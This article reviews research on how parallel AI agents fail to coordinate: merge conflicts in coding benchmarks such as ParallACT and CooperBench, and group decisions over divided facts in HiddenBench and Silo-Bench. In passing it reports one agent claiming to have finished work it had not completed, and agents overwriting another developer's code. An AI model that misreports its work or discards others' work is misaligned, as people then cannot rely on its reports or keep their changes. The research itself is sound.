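Such conflicts have plenty of opportunity to occur. Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found that 79% were open at the same time as another agent-written one in the same project. When they merged a sample of these pairs using Git, they found textual conflicts in 20% of the pairs written by the same agent product and 42% of those written by different ones. When Subramanian and colleagues compared the two kinds of pair within the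 same 60 projects, the gap narrowed to 28% against 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. But neither study built or ran the merged code, so neither could detect a semantic conflict.

The closest estimate comes from human programmers. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,694 past merges in three open-source projects that had usable tests. Git reported textual conflicts in 266. The other 1,428 merged cleanly, but 24 of them wouldn't build and 109 built but failed their tests. Together, these failures made up about 9% of the clean merges, ranging from 5% in the Git project to 34% in the programming language Perl. The count includes any merge that failed a test, even if one side's change had already broken that test, so part of the 9% may come from the problem that first misled the STALE researchers. The count may also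 miss faults that no test covered.

Brun and colleagues built a tool, Crystal, that checks developers' changes together before they publish them. By default, it looks for new changes every ten minutes, merges them in a separate copy, builds the result and runs the project's tests. If the combination fails, it warns the developers while they still remember what they did. The same approach should work for agents, but it can miss conflicts that the tests don't cover.

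Da Silva and colleagues tried to generate the missing tests automatically. Their tool runs each generated test on the original program, each change alone and the merged version. A test that fails only on the merged version points to a conflict. With the best combination of test generators, the tool found 9 of 28 known conflicts and raised few false alarms. These generators predate coding agents, which might write better tests, especially if they can read both changes.

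### What a message about finished work repaired

Telling the second agent what the first has changed can prevent many of these failures. In the synthetic tasks, Xia and colleagues gave the blind agent a message of about 130 tokens with the new names, arguments or types. The average number of failures fell 98%, from 2.50 to 0.04.

In the constructed tasks, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded with the message. Every run succeeded when the change affected the type of the returned value, and the success rate was high for renames. It was lower when the change added a required argument, because the agent sometimes added the argument to the function itself. Both sides had then edited the same lines, so Git reported a textual conflict. Among the runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, which implies that about 12 of the 19 unsuccessful runs ended in a textual conflict. A conflict is better than a clean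 merge that hides the fault, because someone at least learns that the changes don't fit. Results varied widely between functions. All nine runs succeeded for five of the 12 functions, but only three did for `urlencode`, which prepares text for use in web addresses.

In the price cache example, worker A didn't rename a function or change its arguments, so a list of changed interfaces would be empty. Its message would have to state the new rule, that every price change must delete the cached copy, and worker A would have to realise that others might need to know it. In *AI agent collisions* (2026), Hall, a programmer, recommends agreeing on the interface first and letting both agents build against a shared test of it. This would prevent the failures over renamed functions, but it would prevent the outdated price only if the test required every way of changing a price to affect the next read.

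The messages in STALE were also better than those parallel workers usually get. They were generated from the prepared changes, so each was a complete and correct description of finished work. In effect, the agent was working after the other change, with a summary in place of the code. When two workers run at the same time, worker A may not have chosen the new name when worker B writes the call, or may change it again afterwards. Messages sent during the work can describe only a plan or an unfinished change, and STALE didn't test whether such messages help.

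## Two developers' agents in one repository: what messages repair

STALE left open whether messages help while both agents are still working. Two developers' agents may not communicate at all. Each developer gives an agent a request without knowing about the other developer's request, and no coordinator sees both. The agents then edit separate copies of one repository, the folder that holds a program's code and its change history.

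*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a test set of 155 pairs of such requests. In 85 pairs, the requests compete for the same code. One version of that code can satisfy both, but merging two separate solutions isn't enough to produce it. In the other 70, which the researchers call complementary, each request covers one side of a connection between two pieces of code, so both solutions have to use the same interface.

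The first request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real projects. The researchers wrote the second request for 27 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it for the other 128. They kept a pair only if tests confirmed that the two requests interacted in the intended way. Because every pair was selected this way, ParallACT can measure how well agents coordinate when they need to, but not how often that need arises.

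### Two requests for one function

One competing pair concerns Ansible, a program for setting up and managing computers. Its function `isidentifier` checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name. Developer A wants the function to reject letters such as ř and the words `True`, `False` and `None`, whichever version of Python is running. Developer B wants an option to accept names with dots, such as `foo.bar`. In simplified form, this version satisfies both:

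```python
def isidentifier(name, allow_dotted=False):            # developer B
    if allow_dotted and "." in name:                   # developer B
        return all(isidentifier(part) for part in name.split("."))
    return (name.isascii() and name.isidentifier()     # developer A
            and not keyword.iskeyword(name))
```

If the option is on and the name contains a dot, the function splits the name at the dots and applies A's rules to each part.

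Claude Opus 4.8 solved this pair when one agent had both requests. When two agents worked in parallel without knowing about each other, A's agent rewrote the rules and left out the option, while B's agent added the option to the old rules. Each change passed its own tests. Both agents had edited the same lines, so Git reported a conflict, and no merging method the researchers tried produced code that passed both sets of tests. The agents also failed in every other parallel setting, even when each could read the other's request. When they worked one after the other, B's agent started from A's new code, and the result passed.

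### Two requests that need each other

A complementary pair involves Vuls, a program that looks for known security flaws. It converts what a network device reports about itself into standard names for the device's hardware and software, and looks up those names in databases of flaws. Developer A wants Vuls to recognise the hardware of a device called FortiSwitch. Developer B wants Vuls to choose the software names based on the hardware it recognises. With only A's change, Vuls names the hardware correctly but labels the software as that of a different product line, while with only B's, it finds no FortiSwitch hardware and gives no software name.

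The researchers' own solutions edit different lines and merge cleanly. But B's agent didn't know that another agent was handling the hardware name, so it wrote code to produce one itself. That code overlapped with A's and caused a textual conflict. Keeping both changes would have listed the hardware twice. Telling each agent that another was working on a related request was enough to solve this pair, but with only one run per setting, the success could have been luck.

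### How much each kind of coordination helped

Mediratta and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 50 competing and 35 complementary pairs of requests. As a baseline, one agent received both requests. In the parallel settings, two agents worked at the same time on separate copies of the repository, and the researchers merged the results. Some agents knew nothing about each other. Others knew that another agent was working on a related request but couldn't contact it.

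Two other settings let the agents exchange messages. In the first, the prompt suggested that they check for messages periodically. In the second, it required them to synchronise by exchanging plans before starting, reporting each significant change, and comparing assumptions before finishing. In the last setting, the second agent waited for the first to finish and continued from its code.

The table shows how many pairs each setting solved. Cost is in tokens, weighted by price, with one agent as 1.

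| Setting | Competing: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Told of each other | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Synchronisation points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |

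Some of these differences are only a few pairs: on the competing requests, 26% is 13 pairs and 20% is 10, so the table doesn't show that messages did harm. The gap between one agent and two unaware agents was statistically significant for both kinds of request, meaning it would rarely arise by chance alone. Awareness made no significant difference, and neither did adding messages or synchronisation points to it. Working in turn was significantly better than working unaware on the competing requests, but on the complementary ones the improvement was just short of significant (p = 0.065).

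The researchers also tried giving each agent its own inbox instead of one shared message file. With inboxes and synchronisation points, the agents solved 32% of the competing pairs, significantly more than unaware agents, but at 2.23 times the cost of a single agent. This setup was the best of four messaging variants, so some of its lead may be luck.

*How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) gives another reason to distrust small gains. It tested two ways of sharing information between agents against a baseline without sharing and found no detectable effect. But the relevant comparisons contained only 8 to 17 informative pairs of runs, so the study could have missed a real effect.

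Mediratta and colleagues have stronger evidence from GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next, which are all open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download them. They ran each model in two agent programs, Claude Code and Codex, on all 155 pairs. On average, one agent solved 60% of the competing pairs and 72% of the complementary ones, while two agents unaware of each other solved 19% and 53%. Telling the agents about each other left the rate for competing pairs at 19% and raised the rate for complementary pairs to 58%. Messages brought the rates to 24% and 66%, and synchronisation points brought them to 27% and 64%.

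The gains from messages over awareness alone were significant when the researchers pooled all six combinations of model and program, but usually not within a single combination. Pooling counts each pair of requests six times, so it overstates the amount of independent evidence.

Messages recovered about two thirds of the lost performance on the complementary requests, but on the competing requests the open-weight models regained at most a fifth. The researchers' conclusion that a message channel recovers only a small part of the loss therefore describes the competing requests well, but not the complementary ones. An agent that needs to know a function's name can get it from a message, while two agents that have to rewrite the same function need to do more than exchange names.

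Taking turns helped with both kinds. The open-weight models solved 60% and 71% this way, almost the same as a single agent. Reversing the order lowered their score on competing pairs to 46%. Giving each agent a second turn nearly doubled the cost for these models without improving the results.

Mediratta and colleagues consider turn-taking impractical for large organisations because the last of a hundred agents would have to wait for 99 others.

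In another setting, a coordinator received both requests and had to delegate them to two workers without writing any code itself. With Opus 4.8, it solved 58% of the competing pairs and 77% of the complementary ones, close to the single agent's results. The open-weight models did worse, at 46% and 59%. The coordinator could run the workers in parallel or one after the other, so these figures don't show how much its instructions contributed.

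### Passing one's own tests

The parallel agents could mostly do their own tasks. When Opus 4.8 agents worked unaware of each other on competing requests, 68% of agent A's changes and 92% of agent B's passed their own tests. The reported figures imply that both passed in 62% of the pairs, the same rate at which one agent solved both requests. However, only 16% of the pairs worked after their changes were merged.

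The researchers then let agents run the tests that would grade them. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests solved 98% of the competing pairs. Two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%, even though each agent's change passed its own tests 98% of the time. For the open-weight models, the figures were 96% and 32%.

The single agent could run a joint check on its code and fix what failed. Each parallel agent had a perfect check for its own work, but neither could run the other's tests or see the merged code. The researchers didn't try letting the parallel agents test the merged code, which would have separated the benefit of the joint check from the benefit of writing only one version.

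For the complementary pairs, the graders used only a joint test. An agent with half the solution couldn't have passed it, so there was no parallel version of this experiment. A single agent that could run the joint test solved all 35 pairs.

### Which failures were silent

Mediratta and colleagues read every failed Opus 4.8 run in the single-agent and parallel settings. In the single-agent setting, 92% of failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as putting code in the wrong function or returning the wrong value.

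In 58% of the parallel failures on competing requests, both changes passed their own tests but no way of combining them worked. Git reported a textual conflict in 98% of those cases, so they were rarely silent.

The complementary requests more often failed without a warning from Git. In 53% of those failures, the changes merged cleanly but used different names, arguments or data shapes. In the researchers' simplified example, one agent writes a function that returns a list, while the other's code expects a dictionary, which stores values under names.

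The low scores on competing requests depend partly on how the researchers handled textual conflicts. They counted a pair as solved if any of three methods worked: applying both sets of edits in sequence, an ordinary Git merge, or a small language model that resolves conflicts. The small model raised Opus 4.8's score in the unaware setting only from 14% to 16%. But it has just half a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of what leading models have, and its training data included the conflicting lines and a few lines around them, but not the developers' requests.

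In a company, a developer would probably hand such a conflict to a capable agent along with both requests. That agent's task would resemble the single agent's, so it might solve many of the pairs that count as failures here, though Mediratta and colleagues didn't test this. This approach would help less with the complementary failures, because nobody has a reason to call the agent when the merge is clean.

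### What the agents wrote, and when they read it

In 94% of the runs with a message channel, both Opus 4.8 agents sent messages, and most sent their first before editing any code. On competing requests, 88% of conversations discussed the code that both agents had to change, so missing or off-topic messages were not the main problem. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled the conversations and agreed with a researcher on 90% of a sample of 30.

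The agents read the messages too late. They eventually read about two thirds of them, but only 21 to 23% before their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents tended to check for messages at the start of their work, often before the other agent had decided anything, and at the end, when changing plans would have meant rewriting finished code.

Many agents still reached a concrete agreement, for example on a name, a list of arguments or who would edit which code. They did so in 59% of conversations about competing requests and 74% of those about complementary ones. On the competing requests, synchronisation points raised the agreement rate to 72%, from 46% with free messaging. Runs with an agreement also succeeded more often (36% against 24% on competing requests, 75% against 57% on complementary ones), though the agents may simply have found it easier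 to agree on easier pairs.

On competing requests, 61% of the runs in which the agents concretely agreed on a design still ended in a textual conflict. The agents had agreed on what to build but not on who would build it. In some runs, both built the agreed design in the same function but chose different variable names, quotation marks or orders of lines, which Git treated as rival changes. In others, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code.

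Another setting gave each agent the other's complete request as well as a message channel. Opus 4.8 then solved 56% of the competing pairs and 83% of the complementary ones, close to a single agent's results. The agents reached an agreement in all 48 of the conversations about competing requests that the researchers analysed, and in 85% they assigned the disputed code to one agent. Textual conflicts fell from 65% of runs to 15%. Runs in which the agents assigned an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. A lock on the code could enforce such an assignment. In 15% of runs, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so there was little parallel work. On the competing requests, this setting cost 2.74 times as much as a single agent.

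The other agent's request may not explain the whole improvement, because the prompt also told the agents that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards. It also gave them a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a message. The ordinary messaging prompts mentioned neither the merge nor the command, and an agent that doesn't know about the merge has little reason to consider who edits which lines.

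### Why edit history led to more overwriting

When agents took turns, they overwrote each other's work more often if they could see the record of earlier edits. The researchers had expected the record to help agents preserve that work. They counted an overwrite when an agent removed at least half the lines the previous agent had just added. Overwrites rose from 15% of handovers without the record to 30% with it. In runs with four turns, the share in which an agent restored lines the other had removed also rose, from 15% to 39%.

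In runs where each agent took one turn, overwriting was associated with worse results for the developer whose agent went first. That developer's request worked in 37% of runs with an overwrite and 73% of runs without one. The second developer's request worked about equally often either way.

The agents' transcripts suggest why. An agent that saw only the current files tended to treat the earlier agent's code as part of the program and build on it. An agent that also had the history could see that another agent had just written those lines. It compared them with its own request, judged them a failed attempt at the same task, and replaced them. The history also let it restore an older version with a single command.

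Agents could easily make this mistake because the researchers' prompt had them continue from another agent's work in the repository without mentioning that the other agent had a different request. The history showed which lines had changed, but agents also needed to know why. A sentence such as "these edits serve another developer's request and must keep working" might have reversed the effect, but the researchers didn't test one.

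### The earlier result with teammates

*CooperBench*, from January 2026, studied an easier situation with weaker models. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents must add different features to the same code, which comes from one of 12 open-source libraries. The agents know that they are working in parallel and that someone will merge their changes, and their prompt includes an instruction to coordinate. New messages appear automatically in an agent's next prompt.

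Pairs still did much worse than single agents. GPT-5 completed 48% of the tasks when one agent built both features, and 28% when two agents built one each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 26%, and MiniMax-M2 from 36% to 14%. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Messages between agents reduced textual conflicts but did not improve the final results. With ordinary Git merging, GPT-5's success rate rose from 14% without messages to 20% with them. Once the researchers added automatic conflict resolution, the rate was 28% with or without messages, because messages had mainly prevented conflicts that software could also resolve. None of the five models gained significantly from messages, though agents used up to 20% of their steps on them.

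Agents can agree on which lines to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failure, two agents each had to add an option to a function that sorts items into groups in Jinja2, a library for generating web pages and other text. One option, `case_sensitive`, controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as different, and was supposed to be off by default. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The second agent then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent had earlier stated the right value, but neither noticed the contradiction.

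The researchers also read 50 failed runs closely and sorted the causes into three classes:

- **Expectation (42%).** An agent has clearly said what it is doing, but the other acts as though it hadn't. In one run, an agent warned its partner not to add a certain pattern for checking identifiers because it was adding the pattern itself. The partner added its own version anyway, without the required curly brackets, and that version ended up in the merged program.
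- **Commitment (32%).** An agent doesn't do what it promised. One promised to add two options to a function and reported that both were in place, but the merged code had only one.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents fail to exchange what they need. One asked which of two approaches its partner preferred, got no answer, and both carried on with different assumptions.

Agents that sent a plan in their first turn ended in a textual conflict 29% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The advantage held at most levels of difficulty, so it wasn't just that agents planned more on easy tasks.

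*CooperBench* suggests that late reading of messages and ignorance of the merge may not fully explain the ParallACT results. Its agents received messages automatically and knew about the merge, yet messages still didn't raise their success rate. Unlike the agents in ParallACT's most successful parallel setting, they never saw each other's full request. However, the models in *CooperBench* are older, and the researchers reported that many of their messages were vague, repetitive or false, while those studying ParallACT found that its Opus 4.8 agents mostly discussed the right code.

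### Do newer models close the gap?

Newer models write better messages, but pairs of them still complete fewer tasks than single agents. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 of 47 *CooperBench* tasks, while two agents with ordinary messaging completed 13. That is half the single agent's total, a slightly smaller share than GPT-5's pairs achieved on the full benchmark.

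Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, turns lessons from earlier trouble into rules. Agents propose a rule, such as requiring a review and new tests for every interface change. Once the rule is approved, the software applies it when choosing the next action or deciding whether to accept a change. Two agents using Relic completed 28 of the 47 tasks. That is two more than the single agent completed, a difference that could easily be chance, though Du and colleagues present it as a reversal of the usual loss. The improvement from 13 is much larger, but it reflects the whole system and not only the rules.

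A separate experiment isolates the effect of enforcement. New agents received rules that earlier agents had made for other software projects. Without rules, the agents got 25.4% of the tested behaviour right. With the rules as text they got 34.6% right, and when the software also enforced the rules they got 41.2% right. This fits the failures above, in which agents made sensible agreements and then didn't keep them.

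Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the full benchmark's 652 tasks as broken. Relic's pairs completed 371 of the remaining 469, or 79%. If no solution could pass the excluded tasks, the original scores for single agents and pairs were both too low and can't be compared directly with the 79%.

### Why finished work is easier to use

In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, a short message about a finished change repaired 82% of runs. In ParallACT, no messages between parallel agents came close to that rate on competing requests. The tasks aren't directly comparable, since most of the STALE changes left the second agent with one obvious correction, such as using a function's new name. But ParallACT's own results also suggest that messages help less with competing requests, because agents that took turns did far better on them than agents that exchanged messages, and at a lower cost.

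When two agents work in parallel, both can still change their plans. If each switches to the other's format at the same time, their formats still won't match. Once one agent has finished its change, the other has a fixed target and is the only one that has to adapt.

The second agent also learns about a finished change before it writes any code, whereas parallel agents read fewer than a quarter of their messages that early. The information is more reliable too, because a message sent during the work contains either an intention, which the sender may abandon, or a claim about code in another copy of the repository, which the receiver can't check. *CooperBench* suggests that agents paste the actual function signature into the message, which would at least let the receiver compare it with the merged code.

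Even with a complete and timely description of A's change, B can still cause a textual conflict if it has to edit the same lines, because it is editing the old version. B has to start from A's new code, as the second agent did in the Ansible example. Developers could reduce the waiting this causes by making only overlapping requests take turns and running the rest in parallel. But someone would have to recognise the overlap before the work starts, and neither developer's request mentions the other's.

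## Facts divided among agents: how a group agrees on the wrong choice

Agents can talk before they choose and still agree on the wrong option if each of them knows something the others don't. This can happen even when the group only has to make a decision, with no files to merge or edits to overwrite.

A group can choose wrongly because an agent doesn't share a fact, or because the others receive the fact but fail to combine it with what they already know. Both failures can lead to the same wrong vote, but they need different remedies, because more disclosure won't help a group that already has all the facts.

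### Three facts against one

Suppose four agents have to choose between two conference venues, A and B. All four know that A is cheaper, larger and closer to the station. Each also knows one advantage of B that the others don't.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Cheaper, larger, closer | Free cancellation |
| Agent 2 | Cheaper, larger, closer | Step-free access |
| Agent 3 | Cheaper, larger, closer | Better sound equipment |
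| Agent 4 | Cheaper, larger, closer | Catering included |
| All four together | 3 facts | 4 facts |

Each agent sees three reasons for A and one for B. If every reason counts equally, they all vote for A, even though B is the better choice, because together they know four reasons for B and only three for A. Psychologists call this arrangement of facts a hidden profile.

When four agents vote for A based on the same three facts, their votes together are no stronger evidence than one vote. A coordinator that sees only the votes can't tell this case from one in which four agents reached the same answer from separate evidence.

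A discussion could correct the mistake, but only if all four agents share their facts. An agent that hears one new fact has three reasons for A and two for B, and a second new fact makes it a tie. Only an agent that has heard the facts from all three others sees B ahead. If each agent mentions its own fact with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, the chance that all four facts come out is only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

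### How people handle the task

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested this with students. Groups of four chose among three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate had four bad points, but Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In the remaining groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. Only 18% of those groups chose A, although the members together had the full profiles. The researchers had also warned them that others might have different information.

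Discussion didn't help the groups whose partial profiles favoured candidate B. The share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how facts enter a conversation. A fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up than one that a single person knows. If each of four members has a hypothetical 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member has a 30% chance of coming up, and a fact known to all four has a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance. People also tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. All seven groups that chose A from partial profiles included at least two members who preferred A from the start.

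*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) gives further evidence of this failure to pass on information. In the study's three-person groups, decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the members discussed.

People also fail to combine what they hear. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates, then a written record of a discussion that included every fact. The participants still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they rated facts that supported their first preference more highly than facts that contradicted it. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) concluded from later experiments, in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, that almost half of all groups would fail for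 this reason even if they exchanged every relevant fact.

### Anthropic's groups of four

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar experiment with several Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investing and buying property. The agents could discuss the choice before each one voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the majority voted for the option that the pooled facts supported.

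Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models were right 17 to 36% of the time. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, voting by coin toss would have produced a correct majority 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the models could weigh the evidence when they had it, and the groups' errors came from how the agents worked together.

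The experiment doesn't show at which step the group fails. For the group to choose correctly, an agent has to recognise that its own fact matters and share it, and the others have to give it enough weight to change their minds. Anthropic compares the result to studies of people, who either never volunteer unshared facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed, but it doesn't report how often the agents did each.

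### HiddenBench: facts that never come out

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports an experiment that separates the two failures. Its test set, HiddenBench, contains 65 tasks. In one, the four leaders of a village must choose where to evacuate. They all know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, and that both offer good shelter. The third option, North Hill, has a less comfortable school. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but not the driveway.

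One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. But a truck heading for a tunnel is no reason to avoid East Town until someone mentions the fire. An agent may keep such a fact to itself because the fact looks irrelevant on its own. (In the venue example, by contrast, each agent can see that its fact favours B.)

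The researchers tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, all from 2025 or earlier. After discussion, agents with divided facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67%. Models that did well alone did not always do well in groups, where the GPT-5 models did no better than the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 also wrote 57 of the tasks. The researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only its own share, so the average gap partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

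To find out where the information was lost, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and added everything each agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. These groups had therefore failed almost entirely because the agents didn't pass on what they knew. By contrast, the people in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment usually failed even when they had every fact.

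The set-up made it harder for agents to volunteer facts. The prompt limited each message to one or two sentences and left out the possibility that the others might know different things. The limit still left enough room for an agent to share a fact about a dam, which takes only one sentence.

Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23% of the time after 15 rounds of messages and 13% after 20. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though groups of different sizes had different tasks.

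### Silo-Bench: data that arrives and answers that don't match

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that agents exchange information readily but can't combine it. Their 30 tasks are calculations, such as finding the largest number or sorting a long list, on data divided among 2 to 100 agents. Every agent has to submit the answer for the whole data set. The instructions describe the structure of the task, so an agent has good reason to expect that the others need its data.

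Averaged over all tasks and group sizes, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. Some of the failures are due to the size of the data, which grew with the number of agents, but dividing the data lowered success rates further. On the hardest third of the tasks, a single GPT-OSS agent succeeded 80% of the time with the smallest data sets, while two agents with half the data each succeeded 41% of the time. Groups of 50 agents never succeeded, while a single agent with the same data succeeded 27% of the time.

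The failures that Liu and colleagues counted are more mixed than their conclusion. They analysed about 300 runs, of which half succeeded, and found three problems that often occurred together:

- **Answering too early (37% of runs).** An agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. One did so after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, and answered 208 instead of 114.
- **No agreement (30%).** The agents submitted different answers. In one run, 100 agents produced 12 different results.
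- **Wrong calculation (29%).** The logs confirm that an agent had received all the data, but its answer was still wrong, for example 619 instead of 620.

Only the wrong calculations are clearly failures to combine the data. An agent that answers early doesn't have all the data yet, even if the others are willing to send it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute early answers to missing synchronisation, meaning nothing made the agents wait for each other. Agents can disagree because they received different data or because they made different mistakes with the same data.

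Liu and colleagues also report that on the easiest tasks, DeepSeek's answers earned 88% of the possible partial credit but were fully correct only 62% of the time. They take this as a sign that the agents held nearly all the information they needed. But an answer can also be nearly right because the agents never received a few of the numbers.

Comparing what the tasks demand makes the two benchmarks easier to reconcile. HiddenBench gives each group a handful of sentences that are easy to combine once shared, but an agent has to realise that a fact it holds matters to someone else. In Silo-Bench, the agents can tell which data matters, but they have to do exact calculations on a lot of it and know when they have enough. Parallel agents on a real job may face both difficulties.

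### Getting the facts out before the vote

The easiest remedy is to tell agents that their information may differ. On three HiddenBench tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 37%. Telling the agents to share all their information raised it to 47%, about halfway from 23% to the 73% that single agents achieved with all the facts.

A fixed procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. The table compares this procedure with other arrangements on the same 18 tasks.

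| How the agents shared facts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of facts and objections, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent disclosed everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The HiddenBench agents did best with full disclosure, just as the coding agents in ParallACT did best in parallel when each could read the other's complete request. But each HiddenBench agent had only a few facts. A worker that has spent an hour reading files can't fit everything it learned into one message. It has to judge what the others need to know, which the HiddenBench agents failed to do.

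Research on people suggests that it also matters when group members state their preferences. The business writer Palmquist describes a study in which groups that kept quiet about their favourite candidates found the best one more readily than groups that began by announcing them. The HiddenBench procedure only partly holds preferences back, since it puts the vote last but asks for objections to a favourite from the start. Li and colleagues tested the procedure as a whole, so it's unclear how much each part contributed.

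Having one agent collect the evidence is only a partial remedy. The summarising agent in HiddenBench worked only from what the others had already disclosed, and a summary can also lose facts. This may be why GPT-4.1 gained so little. Gemini gained much more, either because the summaries helped it combine the facts or because they showed the agents what was still missing.

One agent can collect facts for the group if the others send it the right facts, and few enough for it to handle. In Silo-Bench, agents sometimes chose a collector without being told to. When 20 DeepSeek agents had to find the largest number, nearly all of them messaged the same agent. This works well because each agent needs to send only its own largest number. On the hardest tasks, however, Liu and colleagues found that a collector lowered the success rate because it had to process too much data.

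*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) left the facts divided among the agents and used a separate program to manage the conversation. Before each message, the program checks how confident the group is, how much the agents disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It can then prompt the agent that has spoken least for facts, or prompt the agent that disagrees most to explain why. Across 12 models, groups that simply took turns solved 26% of the HiddenBench tasks. Groups managed by the program using a few fixed rules solved 83%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's groups rose from 43% to 100%.

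Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues removed the request to the quietest agent, and hardly changed when they removed the request to explain a disagreement. This, too, suggests that the groups failed mainly because agents didn't pass on information. The 83% was also higher than the 70% that the same models averaged with all the facts but no discussion, so discussing the evidence may help models combine it.

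These comparisons need some caution. The program's scores are nearly all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that it ran on 45 of the tasks, while the figures it is compared with cover all 65. The program also tries every available request before choosing one, so each message takes several times as much computation as usual.

### When to believe a lone voice

Passing on a fact doesn't help if the other agents dismiss it. In a hidden profile, each decisive fact comes from a single agent and contradicts what the others believe. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will do better on these tasks, but Anthropic warns that it will also be easier to mislead.

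Anthropic measured this risk in a separate experiment. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the instructions didn't mention that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could notice when one scout contradicted the others. As that scout's rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

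Making an agent generally more trusting would help in one experiment and hurt in the other. Mythos 5 did well in both, so a model can avoid this trade-off if it judges each claim separately. Judging claims is harder in a hidden profile than with the scouts, because when only one agent knows a fact, no other agent can confirm it.

Encouraging disagreement for its own sake has mixed results. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to take an opposing position, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups on HiddenBench tasks rose from 23% to 49%, but that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 89% to 31%. An instruction to disagree gives an agent no new evidence, and the others may not be able to tell its objections from real ones. An agent that does have evidence could send the source document, so that the others can check the claim instead of deciding whether to trust the sender.

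## A research team of search agents: gaps, duplicates and double counting

In HiddenBench and Silo-Bench, the researchers decided which agent got which facts. Agents that search the web find their own, so two of them can find the same fact, and all of them can miss another. The coordinator has to notice these duplicates and gaps from a few short reports.

### How Anthropic's research system worked

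Anthropic described its research system as it stood in June 2025. A user sends a question to the coordinator, which makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The coordinator then starts several workers, typically three to five, and gives each one part of the question. Each worker searches, judges the results, adjusts its next query and reports what it found. When all of them have finished, the coordinator combines the findings and decides whether to send out more workers. Finally, a separate agent goes through the report and the collected documents and attaches a source to each claim.

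On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched step by step and failed, while the team split up the task and found the answer.

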